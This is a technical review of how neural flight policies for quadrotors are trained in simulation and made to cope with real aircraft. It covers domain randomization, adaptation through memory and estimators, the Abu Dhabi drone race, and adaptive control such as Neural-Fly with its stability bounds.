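# Learning to fly from real flights after simulator training: methods, crash risk and oversight

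## Flight policies trained in simulation and why real aircraft differ

A quadrotor is an aircraft that uses four propellers to lift and steer. It has no wing or tail to steady it, so an onboard computer must correct its orientation many times a second or it tumbles. Engineers traditionally wrote formulas for these corrections and tuned them to one airframe. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks to make the corrections instead. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) notes that such networks have already beaten human champions at drone racing.

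Most of these networks learn in a simulator, and their weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed during real flights. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (Xing, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "train-once, deploy-forever". It works as long as the real aircraft behaves enough like the simulated one, but the two always differ somewhat, and researchers disagree about how to handle the difference. Most of their evidence comes from small quadrotors, weighing between about 30 g and a few kilograms, and much of it from indoor laboratories where fixed cameras measure the aircraft's position.

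### What a flight policy observes and commands

A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the aircraft senses into its next command. The racing policy of Ferede and colleagues takes 20 numbers as input. Nine give the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude relative to the next gate, four give the position and heading of the gate after that, three give the aircraft's rotation rates, and four give its propeller speeds. A network with three layers of 64 units and roughly 9,900 weights turns these into four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each motor. It does this a thousand times a second.

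Many policies do not command the motors directly. *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five levels of command, from highest to lowest: position, velocity, attitude with thrust, rotation rates with thrust, and the thrust of each rotor. The higher the level, the more a conventional controller has to do. A common compromise is the thrust and body-rate command, with one number for total thrust and three for the desired rates of rotation about the aircraft's own axes.

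On the 330 g quadrotor in *MAVEN* (2026), a small onboard computer runs the policy 100 times a second and sends desired rotation rates and throttle to a 10 g autopilot. The autopilot compares the desired rates with the measured ones, corrects the difference, and mixes the result with the throttle into four motor commands. It can therefore correct rotation errors without help from the policy, but it has no comparable check on total thrust. If the propellers deliver less lift than the aircraft needs, the policy has to make up the shortfall.

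### Training by trial, in a simulator

Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial. A designer writes a formula for reward, the policy flies, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that earned more. One such run, simulated or real, with its states and commands recorded, is a rollout. If $s_t$ is the state of the aircraft at step $t$, $a_t$ the command and $r$ the reward, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximize

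$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each update, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$, with a small step size $\alpha$. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimates that direction from many rollouts with some randomness in the commands. Differentiable simulators can compute it directly, with fewer rollouts.

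The reward can be simple. Ferede and colleagues use a formula that adds reward for each metre gained towards the next gate, subtracts 0.001 times the rate of rotation, and subtracts 10 for a collision, which also ends the rollout. It does not specify how to bank into a turn. Their discount factor is 0.999 at 100 steps a second, so a reward seven seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

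Training takes a great many trials. Ferede's team trained each policy for 100 million steps of a hundredth of a second each, or about 278 hours of uninterrupted flight. In the earlier *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019) flew 40 simulated rollouts of seven seconds before each of 3,000 updates, or roughly 233 hours in total. Training also begins with random weights, so the early flights are mostly crashes.

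Training a policy from scratch on real aircraft would be ruinous. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *E2E-Fly* that a crash can wreck the onboard sensors and computer along with the airframe. Molchanov and colleagues objected on safety grounds to running untrained policies on robots at all. A simulated crash damages nothing, and a hundred simulated aircraft can fly at once. Sun and colleagues completed the 50 million steps of a hovering task in about 40 minutes on a single desktop machine. Before attempting free flight, they moved the policy to a second simulator with different physics, then had it fly a real quadrotor in an empty room while a computer supplied images of virtual obstacles.

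### Where the simulated and the real aircraft part

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulated and the real aircraft respond to the same command. Part of it is measurement error. Sun and colleagues weighed their aircraft but had to calculate its resistance to rotation from a digital model, to within about 10%. Nominally identical parts also differ. When Ferede and colleagues fitted their simulator to flight data from a quadrotor with 3-inch propellers, the effect on roll was 598, 615 and 650 for three of the motors and 479 for the fourth.

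Part of the gap also comes from effects that the simulator omits or simplifies, such as drag and delay. Molchanov and colleagues trained without drag. In the aircraft of Sun and colleagues, a motor takes 35 milliseconds to complete about two thirds of a commanded change in speed. Sending commands from a ground computer added about 90 milliseconds, during which an aircraft flying at 5 m/s covers 45 cm. Computing on board cut that added delay to under 30 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues warn that a delay missing from the simulator can cause rapid oscillation or loss of control in real flight.

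Sensors can also cause problems. At racing speed, propeller vibration pushed the accelerometer on Ferede's aircraft past its 16 g limit, so the team mounted the electronics on pads of damping gel.

Training can also magnify a flaw in the simulator. Molchanov and colleagues observe that an untrained network issues jerky, incoherent commands, and that if the simulated motors respond instantly, training may settle on behaviour that no physical motor could follow. They therefore simulated lag and noise. The benefit was modest in gentle flight. On a figure-eight flown at up to 1.6 m/s, the policy trained with both strayed an average of 19 cm from the reference path, compared with 21 cm without the lag and 24 cm without the noise.

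Careful measurement reduces all of these differences, but it helps much less with conditions that change afterwards, such as the wind, payload, battery charge and wear listed by Xing and colleagues. A draining battery is a mild example. When Ferede and colleagues repeated each test three times, from a full battery to a nearly empty one, the top speed of their fastest 3-inch policy fell from 12.0 to 11.4 m/s. Wind and payload can change much more abruptly, and often no sensor measures them, so the policy can detect them only through their effect on the aircraft's motion.

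### Domain randomization and its price

The standard remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy on thousands of simulated aircraft, with mass, drag, delays and other settings drawn at random from a range. Training maximizes the average reward over that range, in the hope that the real aircraft falls inside it.

Ferede and colleagues measured how randomization affects a policy's reliability and speed on real aircraft. They trained racing policies in simulation for a 3-inch and a 5-inch quadrotor, varying every fitted parameter by 0, 10, 20 or 30%, and then flew the real aircraft. With no randomization, the policies passed only 5 to 13 gates in a 12-second flight, compared with 46 to 60 in simulation. With 10%, both aircraft got round the track, the larger one at an average of about 8.7 m/s. With 30%, both still got round but were clearly slower, with the larger one averaging 7.0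 m/s. Three short flights per setting on a single track are too few to identify the best percentage. At 20%, for example, the larger quadrotor flew more slowly than at 10% but passed slightly more gates.

Randomization slows the policy because training maximizes average reward across the whole range of simulated aircraft. A policy that cannot tell strong motors from weak ones must give both the same command. Suppose a tight, fast line through a gate succeeds with strong motors but ends in a collision with weak ones. A wider, slower line then earns more reward on average, so the policy flies it even on an aircraft that could have held the fast one. Randomization also protects only within the range it covers. In simulation, the policies trained for one size of quadrotor crashed on the other size in nearly every attempt, even with 30% randomization.

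Researchers disagree about how much randomization a policy needs. Molchanov and colleagues flew real quadrotors with policies trained without randomization, and found that 20% randomization improved performance moderately. A policy trained on the widest range performed more consistently across three aircraft but less accurately. Sun and colleagues do not randomize the physical parameters, and instead measure them and the delays. Speed probably explains some of the disagreement, since a policy can tolerate errors in a figure-eight at 1.6 m/s that it cannot in a race at 12 m/s. But Ferede's team also fitted its simulator to real flights, and its policies trained without randomization still failed.

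### A payload of 60 grams

The effect of an unmodelled change can be calculated for a quadrotor of 192 g, the mass Xing and colleagues use in simulation. Policies of this kind often express thrust per unit of mass, as *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does. The command for hovering is therefore 9.81 m/s², which cancels gravity. For a 192 g quadrotor, that is a force of 1.88 newtons.

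If a 60 g load is hung underneath, the same 1.88 newtons must lift 252 g and yields only 7.47 m/s², which is 2.34 m/s² too little to counter gravity. Without correction, the aircraft falls about 0.29 m in half a second. The motors can produce 14 newtons together, and hovering with the load takes less than 2.5, but the command is wrong for the new mass. The load is realistic, since Pan and colleagues took a 190 g quadrotor to 260 g by fixing a stand beneath it.

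Feedback helps, but only partly. Let the controller add 10 m/s² to its command for every metre the aircraft is below its target. (The figure is illustrative and comes from no particular aircraft.) The descent stops where the enlarged command balances gravity again, at an error $e$ for which

$$\frac{0.192}{0.252}\,(9.81 + 10\,e) = 9.81$$

This gives $e \approx 0.31$ m, so the aircraft hovers steadily 31 cm too low for as long as it carries the load. Doubling the correction would halve the offset, but strong corrections combined with motor delay tend to make an aircraft oscillate.

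The offset persists because this controller has no memory. At the same height and speed, it gives the same command with or without the load, so the aircraft must stay below its target to get extra thrust. A network that receives only the current position, velocity and attitude has the same limitation. Conventional controllers remove the offset with an integral term, which adds up past errors. When Molchanov and colleagues switched off the integral terms of a hand-tuned controller, its average error on the figure-eight rose from 11 to 20 cm.

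### What may change after deployment

Memory is one of several things that designers can allow to change once the aircraft is in use. In order of how much changes, and when, the possibilities are these:

- Nothing changes. The command depends on the current observation alone, and the loaded aircraft hangs low unless training happened to produce a very steep correction.
- The network's memory changes while its weights stay fixed. The policy in *RAPTOR* (2025) carries a hidden state, a set of numbers passed from each step to the next. In *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022) a separate module estimates the aircraft's properties from its flight and feeds them to the policy. Sinking under a hover command shifts those numbers, and the thrust rises.
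- A few coefficients change. A rule adjusts a handful of multipliers during flight according to the error. One coefficient, standing for the unexplained 2.34 m/s², would deal with the payload.
- The weights change between flights. Engineers land the aircraft, use its log to correct the simulator, retrain the policy and fly again.
- The weights change during flight. The same loop of recording, correcting and retraining runs while the aircraft is in the air, and new weights replace the old ones every few seconds.

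Changing behaviour through memory or estimated conditions is adaptation by inference. Changing the policy network itself after deployment is a weight update.

Networks with and without memory both keep their weights fixed in flight, so the network that flies is the same one that passed its tests. Pan and colleagues object that randomization during training cannot cover every condition an aircraft will meet. Another approach is to adjust only a few coefficients in flight. With so few changes, an engineer may be able to prove that the errors stay within bounds. Xing and colleagues object that controllers of this kind depend on a model structure chosen in advance, which may not account for what actually goes wrong.

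Retraining between flights allows the whole network to change and leaves time to test the result on the ground, but it doesn't help on the first flight with the load. Retraining in the air helps during that flight, but the aircraft then flies with weights that nobody has examined.

Choosing among these depends on several questions of fact. One is how many minutes of real flight, and how many broken aircraft, it takes to learn something useful. Another is whether a safety filter, which checks each command before the motors act on it, still works while the policy is changing. A third is whether someone will notice in time if an update computed from a passing gust or a faulty sensor makes the aircraft fly worse. It is also unclear what an aviation authority has approved if it examines the weights an aircraft takes off with and the aircraft lands with different ones.

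## Keeping the trained network fixed

The strongest argument for freezing a policy's weights is that its test results stay valid. An engineer who flies a frozen policy 43 times can combine the flights into a single success rate, because every flight tested the same policy. If the weights changed after each flight, the engineer would have 43 different policies with one trial each.

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report such a rate in *MonoRace* for a racing quadrotor from Delft University of Technology. Their most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, and development or hardware problems caused most of the mishaps. Even after 43 flights, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 76 to 95%. The uncertainty would be far greater if the network were changing.

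Freezing the network also keeps trial and error away from people, because a frozen policy no longer needs the random variation in its commands that training relied on. Its failures are easier to investigate because, if the log holds everything the network received, an engineer can run those inputs through the same weights and reproduce the commands. Aviation regulators also prefer software that doesn't change after they approve it.

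An aircraft's test results also depend on the parts around the network. Another Delft network, M17, crashed in two of its seven flights. Both times, hard manoeuvres and vibration had overloaded the accelerometer and corrupted the aircraft's estimate of its own position. The team then changed the estimator to use accelerations predicted by a physics model whenever the sensor readings differed too much from the predictions. M17 completed two of four flights with the old estimator and all three with the new one. Its weights were the same throughout, but the combined completion rate of five in seven describes neither version of the aircraft. Test results carry over only if engineers also keep the parts around the network fixed, and if they change those parts, they need to test again.

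### A race against human champions

M17 and its successor M16 flew in a competition in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. Popular Science dates the race to November 2025, but *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) had already cited the victory that October. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, had beaten champion pilots in 2022, but the Zurich researchers controlled the track, the hardware and the conditions (TU Delft, 2025). In Abu Dhabi, the organizers designed the track, supplied every team with the same 966 g quadrotor, which had one camera and an inertial sensor, and allowed no external positioning system.

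The Delft system's vision component finds the gates in the camera image, compares them with a map of the course and estimates the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude. A control network turns that estimate into commands for the four motors 500 times a second. The network has the same three-layer design as the racing policy of Ferede and colleagues and is small enough to run on the flight controller's microcontroller.

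The course was two laps through 11 gates with openings 1.5 m wide. The Delft drone won the time trial for autonomous aircraft and then a knockout tournament that included human pilots. Its fastest flight, in the semi-final, took 16.56 seconds by its own timing and 16.59 by the organizers'. The best tournament time among the three champions it beat was 19.71 seconds. None of the three recorded a time in their heat against the drone, and the drone won the final without recording one either. The times show that the drone was faster, but three heats, one without a finishing time, are poor evidence that it was more reliable.

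The control network learned entirely in simulation. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, called the simulator "stripped-down, pure physics" in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The simulator calculated thrust, drag and rotation from the motor speeds and the aircraft's motion. The control network never receives images, so the simulator didn't produce any, which made it fast enough for millions of attempts.

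Most of the networks trained with nearly all of the simulator's parameters varying by 40 or 50%, more than the 30% that Ferede and colleagues had tried earlier. M16, the fastest network, trained with some parameters varying less, by as little as 15%. On M16's fastest lap, the measured forces and rotational accelerations sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%, but the aircraft stayed under control.

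Simulation predicted the real completion times well but the crashes poorly. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the poor crash predictions to errors in the vision system that the simulator did not reproduce accurately. This weakens the case for approving a frozen network on simulated tests alone, since its chance of crashing matters more for approval than its completion time.

### What real flights contributed

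The team used real flights to prepare the simulator, but not as data for the training algorithm. It fitted the parameters' standard values to recordings of high-speed flight. To measure how rotation about one axis affected rotation about the others, the team removed the drone's propellers, threw it spinning into the air and recorded its rotation rates as it fell.

The team also used real flights to correct the camera angles. The camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after impacts and repairs, so the team would fly a lap with one of its safer networks and then run an optimizer on the recorded images. The optimizer adjusted the assumed camera angles to line up the gates projected from the map with the gates in the images. In a test on race data, starting from angles two degrees off, 40 attempts raised the average overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. This correction changed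 the position estimate but not the control network.

Swift's vision system needed a correction trained on positions from a motion-capture system. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another racing system that reached a professional level without any such fine-tuning, including in places where nobody could measure the aircraft's true position. A frozen policy can therefore work with modest real data, at least on a racecourse with gates of known size and position.

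The Delft team also replaced whole networks during the event. It tried different rewards and randomization ranges to trade speed against reliability, and it produced M16 by training M17 further in the simulator. After an early policy overheated the motors by switching them between minimum and maximum, the team added a penalty for abrupt command changes. The weights stayed fixed during every flight, but engineers kept changing the policy between flights in response to what they had seen.

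### Estimating conditions for a fixed policy

The Delft control network has no memory, so it cannot use the past few seconds of flight to detect that a motor has weakened. Adaptation by inference gives a fixed policy that kind of information.

Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, does this with two networks. In simulation, the policy first trains with access to the true conditions, such as the terrain, which an encoder compresses into a short list of numbers $z$. A second network then learns to estimate $z$ from recent sensor readings and commands alone. On the real robot, where the true conditions are unknown, the policy uses the estimate:

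$$\hat z_t = \phi(o_{t-k:t},\, a_{t-k:t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, \hat z_t)$$

Here $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for commands and $k$ for the number of past steps that the second network receives. The weights of $\phi$ and $\pi$ stay fixed, and only $\hat z_t$ changes.

DATT, short for Deep Adaptive Trajectory Tracking (2023), applied the idea to quadrotors with a conventional estimator in place of the second network. The policy trained in simulation with the true disturbing force as an input. In real flight, a formula from adaptive control compares the measured motion with a physics model's prediction and attributes the difference to an outside force. With the 60 g payload described earlier, that difference is the missing 2.34 m/s² of lift. Engineers can easily read and check this estimate, but it describes only the kind of disturbance the designer chose to estimate. DATT also crashed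 in later simulations with strong disturbances.

### One small network for many quadrotors

*RAPTOR* has no separate estimator. Its policy receives 22 numbers describing position, attitude, velocity, rotation rates and its own previous command. A first layer reduces them to 16. A recurrent layer combines these with the hidden state, 16 numbers stored from the previous step, and a last layer produces the four motor commands. The three layers have 368, 1,648 and 68 weights, 2,084 in total.

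The team first tried to train one such network by reinforcement learning across many simulated aircraft, but the training showed no sign of converging. It then split the task in two. It sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, with masses from 20 g to 5 kg and maximum thrust between 1.5 and 5 times their weight, and trained a separate teacher policy for each. Each teacher flies only one aircraft, so it does not need to infer the aircraft's properties. It also receives information that few real aircraft can measure, including motor speeds and any outside force.

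Each of the thousand teachers trained for a million steps of 10 milliseconds. Together they flew almost 2,800 hours in simulation, which took about 34 hours on a laptop.

The small network then learned to copy all the teachers without being told which aircraft it was flying. After a short warm-up in which the teachers flew, the student flew each simulated aircraft itself, and at every step the matching teacher supplied the command it would have given in the same state. Training reduced the average squared difference between the two:

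$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\pi_\theta(o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})-\pi^*_{\Xi}(s_t)\right\|^2\right]$$

$\Xi$ stands for the properties of one aircraft, and $\pi^*_{\Xi}$ is the teacher for that aircraft. The teacher acts on the full state $s_t$, but the student has only its past observations and commands. Two aircraft in the same position may need different commands, so the student can match both teachers only if it infers from this history which aircraft it is flying. Learning to do this took another 1.9 hours of training.

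### How the hidden state identifies the aircraft

The information comes from comparing commands with their effects. If the aircraft sinks under a command that normally lifts it, its thrust is low for its weight. If doubling the motor command quadruples the acceleration, thrust rises with the square of the command. If the motion lags behind each change in command, the motors are slow. Nothing explicitly requires the network to calculate these quantities, but commands that suit the aircraft depend on them.

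To check whether the hidden state contained such information, the *RAPTOR* team recorded new simulated flights of the 1,000 training aircraft and fitted a linear formula that predicted each aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 stored numbers. On flights not used in the fitting, the formula explained about 95% of the variation, with a typical error of about 0.2 for ratios from 1.5 to 5. The estimate quickly reached the right range and kept improving during the flight.

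A good prediction shows that the information is there, but not that the policy uses it. Real flights provide evidence that it does. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor, the quadrotor adjusted to the added weight. Unlike the memoryless controller in the payload example, it did not stay below its target height.

The paper says adaptation takes "milliseconds", but supports this with a demonstration rather than a measured settling time. A pilot manually accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 m/s and switched the policy on in mid-air, with its hidden state at zero. The policy had to identify the aircraft's properties in time to prevent a crash, and it brought the aircraft to a hover. The test shows that the policy adapted fast enough for that recovery, but not that it can identify every property within milliseconds. A property that has little effect on the current manoeuvre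 may take much longer.

The same network, with its weights unchanged, flew ten real quadrotors with masses from 32 g to 2.4 kg. Their average tracking error was 20 cm on a figure-eight lasting 5.5 seconds. On that path, the general policy strayed 19 cm when flying the small Crazyflie, only slightly more than the 17 cm of an existing policy trained specially for that aircraft. Outdoors, the largest quadrotor flew in wind gusting to 10 m/s and hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached. The indoor flights reached only 3 to 4 m/s, however, while the Delft racer exceeded 28 m/s on a course that its networks were trained specifically to fly.

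### Where inference goes wrong

A policy that infers an aircraft's properties from its motion needs accurate and timely motion data. Several of the ten quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down. These aircraft received their velocity directly from external cameras, and the researchers suspected a communication delay. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds. With such a delay, the network associates each acceleration with the wrong command and therefore estimates the thrust incorrectly. Adding a short-term velocity estimate from the accelerometer greatly reduced the bobbing without changing the network's weights.

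Memory can also mislead a policy when its target moves. The policy receives its position and velocity relative to the reference path. If the path suddenly speeds up, the relative velocity jumps, which resembles the effect of impossibly strong motors or even of stronger gravity. *RAPTOR* therefore used randomly moving targets in half of the training flights. The policy still receives no information about where the path will go next. On the fastest paths, some aircraft remained stable but overshot so far that the figure-eight was barely recognizable.

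In one test, the policy flew a simulated quadrotor whose thrust was 12 times its weight, more than twice the maximum in training. The policy kept it stable, but at a substantially wrong height. When the researchers capped the thrust at five times the weight, the same policy tracked its path very well, so the excess thrust almost certainly caused the height error.

### A draining battery

Verraest and colleagues extended inference to a racing policy that works from camera images. *SkyDreamer* receives the outlines of the gates, measured rotation rates and propeller speeds, and it commands the motors directly. In simulation, it trains a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next from past observations and commands. The simulator also supplies true values that would be unknown on a real aircraft, including the drone's position, velocity, camera mounting angles and physical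 properties. The world model learns to recover these values from its hidden state.

One of these properties is the motors' top speed. As the battery drains, its voltage falls and lowers this maximum, so a tight turn that is possible at the start of a flight may be impossible near the end. Verraest and colleagues report that the policy estimates this maximum accurately and adjusts its flight path during the flight. In real flights with the new policy, the same type of drone that raced in Abu Dhabi reached 21 m/s.

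Engineers can check the network's estimates because it can output them as ordinary quantities. If the estimated motor limit falls while the battery is full, either the estimate is wrong or a motor has a fault. The network also estimates the camera angles in flight. At the race, the Delft team had to recalibrate these angles between flights.

### How far a wide training range reaches

Pan and colleagues' objection that no training range covers every condition also applies to inference, because a network can only learn to recognize conditions that occurred in training or resemble them. Supporters of fixed weights reply that the range can be very wide. The heaviest simulated quadrotor in *RAPTOR* weighed 250 times as much as the lightest, and the team says this range arguably covers well over half of the quadrotors in use.

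The policy also worked on some aircraft outside that range. All its simulated quadrotors had rigid frames and four identical propellers, yet it flew a real one with a flexible frame and another with a mix of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers. The aircraft's properties stayed constant during each training flight, but the policy handled a weight added in mid-air. It did much worse with very high thrust. Nobody could have predicted these results from the width of the range alone, so each new condition still needs its own test.

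Widening a range also covers only effects that the simulator contains. Varying mass and drag more widely would not have prepared the policy for late velocity measurements. *RAPTOR* reports that delays and other quirks of the flight controllers' software caused more trouble than inaccurate physical parameters, and proposes adding such delays to future training. Engineers can add an effect once they know about it, but the first aircraft to meet an effect that nobody has thought of will be flying with a policy that was not trained for it.

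Some failures, however, would be just as likely if the network kept changing. In a race with four autonomous drones in the air at once, the Delft drone caught up with slower ones and flew into another team's aircraft. Updating the control network's weights would not have helped, because the drone could not detect other aircraft and none of the network's inputs showed where they were.

### No improvement with experience

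Inference lets a fixed policy respond to the aircraft it is flying, but it doesn't improve the policy over months of use. The hidden state starts from zero each time the policy is switched on. After a hundred flights with the same bent propeller, the policy must identify the propeller's effect again on the next flight, no faster than it did on the first.

Within a flight, the memory retains only the kinds of information that were useful in training. The student in *RAPTOR* trained on five-second flights. It flew real quadrotors for several minutes at a time without getting worse, and a long-exposure photograph shows three loops of a figure-eight almost exactly overlapping. This repeatability makes an aircraft easy to test, but it also means that the aircraft repeats its mistakes. If a draught pushes it off course at the same corner on every lap, it may correct well each time, but its five-second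 training flights did not teach it to lean into the corner beforehand.

Longer training flights with a reward for improving from lap to lap might teach a network to do that. Its designers would still have to anticipate, before deployment, what kind of thing would be worth learning. At Abu Dhabi, engineers cut the time from 17.18 seconds in M17's quarter-final to 16.59 in M16's semi-final by retraining the network on a computer. M17's own weights would have stayed the same however often it flew the course.

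## Adjusting a few coefficients in flight under a stability proof

In adaptive control, engineers write one formula that controls the aircraft and a second that adjusts a few coefficients in the first during flight. If the formulas are simple enough, engineers can often prove stability before the flight, which is much harder for a whole neural network that keeps changing.

### Estimating one missing acceleration

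Suppose a steady downdraught pushes a hovering quadrotor towards the ground. Let $u$ be the commanded thrust per unit mass, $g$ gravity and $d$ the unexplained acceleration, which is negative here. The vertical acceleration is then

$$a = u - g + d$$

The aircraft measures $a$ and knows $u$, so each reading gives a value for $d$. A single reading is noisy, so the controller keeps a running estimate $\hat d$, moves it towards each new reading $d_{\text{meas}}$ at a rate $\gamma$, and subtracts it from the command:

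$$\dot{\hat d} = \gamma\,(d_{\text{meas}} - \hat d), \qquad u = u_{\text{nominal}} - \hat d$$

If $d$ is constant and the readings are accurate, the error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\gamma t}$. With $\gamma = 2$ per second, 5% of the error remains after 1.5 seconds. Correcting for the 60 g payload takes slightly longer, about 2 seconds, because the load also weakens the effect of the extra thrust.

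Another rule uses the tracking error instead of the measured acceleration, and it shows how a stability proof works. Let $s$ combine the errors in position and velocity. A conventional controller shrinks $s$ at a rate $k$, but the uncorrected part of the disturbance keeps feeding it:

$$\dot s = -k s + (d - \hat d)$$

Now let the estimate change in proportion to the tracking error, $\dot{\hat d} = \Gamma s$, where $\Gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation, and define a quantity $V$ that behaves like stored energy:

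$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 + \frac{(d-\hat d)^2}{2\Gamma}, \qquad \dot V = -k s^2$$

The two terms containing $s(d-\hat d)$ cancel when $V$ is differentiated, so $V$ never increases. Neither error can therefore exceed a limit set by the starting value of $V$, and the tracking error decays to zero. This holds for a constant disturbance of any size, provided the aircraft delivers the commanded thrust immediately.

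A changing disturbance is harder to track. If a figure-eight lasts 6.28 seconds and drag rises and falls once per lap, an estimator with a rate of 2 per second lags behind the drag, leaving an error about 45% as large as the variation. A higher rate reduces the lag but passes more sensor noise to the motors.

L1 adaptive control separates estimating a disturbance from correcting for it. It estimates the disturbance as fast as the computer allows, then smooths the estimate with a filter before adding it to the command. The filter keeps rapid fluctuations away from the motors, but it also delays the correction. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this kind of lag limits accuracy on fast paths and in strong wind.

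### Neural-Fly and its learned features

Much of the wind's force on a quadrotor varies with the aircraft's own speed and tilt. If a function already captures that dependence, it can supply the variation within a lap immediately, and the coefficients only have to follow the wind. Neural-Fly, which the team built at the California Institute of Technology, therefore splits the unexplained force $f$ into two parts:

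$$f \approx \phi(x)\,a$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft, $\phi$ is a neural network whose outputs serve as features, and $a$ is a short list of coefficients that mix them. The network stays fixed in flight while the coefficients change.

To train it, the team flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor along random paths in a wind tunnel, for two minutes in each of six constant winds from 0 to 6.1 m/s. A conventional controller flew the quadrotor, so collecting the data required no trial and error. The team recorded the forces 50 times a second and kept only the part that its physics model did not account for. Training on these 12 minutes of data took about five minutes on a desktop computer.

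Each training step takes two samples from the same wind. Least squares finds the coefficients that best fit the first sample, and the algorithm then changes the network so that the same coefficients better predict the force in the second sample.

A quadrotor tilts into the wind, so the network could identify each training wind from the tilt and build its effect into the features, where the coefficients could not properly correct it. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained another network to predict the wind from the features, and penalized features that made the prediction easy.

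In flight, the coefficients follow this rule:

$$\dot{\hat a} = -\lambda \hat a \;-\; P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat a - y) \;+\; P\phi^\top s$$

The middle term reduces the difference between the predicted force $\phi\hat a$ and the measured force $y$, as the one-coefficient estimator did. The last term responds to the tracking error $s$, as in the proof above. The term $-\lambda\hat a$ pulls every coefficient gently towards zero. $R$ sets how much weight the measurements get, and $P$ controls how fast each coefficient moves. Another equation updates $P$ in flight, so that coefficients that are still poorly known can change quickly once informative data arrive.

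A small onboard computer applies the rule 50 times a second and sends thrust and attitude commands to a standard autopilot. In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues considered it impossible to adapt a whole network on board that fast, and warned that doing so could produce unpredictable commands.

### What the Neural-Fly proof assumes

The proof shows that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it lies within a bound:

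$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\tilde q\| \le \sup_t\Big[C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\big(\lambda\|a\| + \|\dot a\|\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\tilde q$ is the position error, $d$ is the part of the force that no combination of the features can reproduce, $\epsilon$ is measurement noise, and $\dot a$ is how fast the conditions change. The three constants depend on the features and the controller settings. Better features and cleaner measurements tighten the bound, and gusts loosen it.

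The bound holds even if the flight path does not reveal every coefficient, a condition many older proofs required. It assumes that the path is smooth enough and that the aircraft obeys the proof's equations of motion, in which the commanded force acts immediately. On the real quadrotor, computation and communication took at least 15 milliseconds and often 30, and the autopilot needed more time to tilt the aircraft. Motors also have a maximum thrust, and O'Connell and colleagues leave behaviour near that limit to further research.

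The theorem also gives no distance in centimetres. To get one, an engineer must assign a value to $d$, and 12 minutes of data in moderate wind cannot establish how badly the features will fit in a storm. A quadrotor can satisfy the theorem and still hit a gate if the bound is wider than the clearance.

### The wind-tunnel tests

The team then flew a figure-eight 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall, six laps per condition, in winds up to 12.1 m/s, twice the strongest wind in the training data. The comparison included L1, INDI (which works out the missing force from measured acceleration) and a conventional controller with an integral term. The team also flew two variants of Neural-Fly to isolate the value of the learned features. One used constant features, so its coefficients estimated the force directly, and the other used features learned from a different drone weighing 1.4 kg. The table gives the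 average tracking error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, other drone's features | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
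| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement over the conventional controller comes from adaptation, since the variant with constant features achieves much of it. The learned features help most in the varying wind, where they cut the error by 43% compared with constant ones. In the strongest steady wind, the advantage over INDI is only 1.4 cm. The features from the other drone did almost as well as the quadrotor's own, which suggests they describe some general effect of wind on quadrotors.

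The 85 cm wide aircraft also flew through 110 cm gates in a 3.1 m/s wind. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind just under 5 m/s, its average error was 7.5 cm. These real flights followed short, repeated paths at a few metres per second.

### Two later controllers, tested only in simulation

Neural-Fly learns its features but uses an update rule that its designers chose. *Meta-Learning for Adaptive Control with Automated Mirror Descent* (Tang, Sun and Azizan, 2024) also learns part of the update rule. It trains its features differently too, by simulating whole flights and directly reducing the tracking error, so the features need to predict the force only as accurately as tracking requires.

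The MIT rule adds an exponent $p$ to gradient descent, which makes a coefficient's step depend on its current size. At $p = 2$ the rule reduces to ordinary gradient descent, where the step does not depend on size. Training set $p$ to 2.2, which makes small coefficients move somewhat faster than large ones. If the other settings are equal, a coefficient 32 times smaller than another takes steps twice as large.

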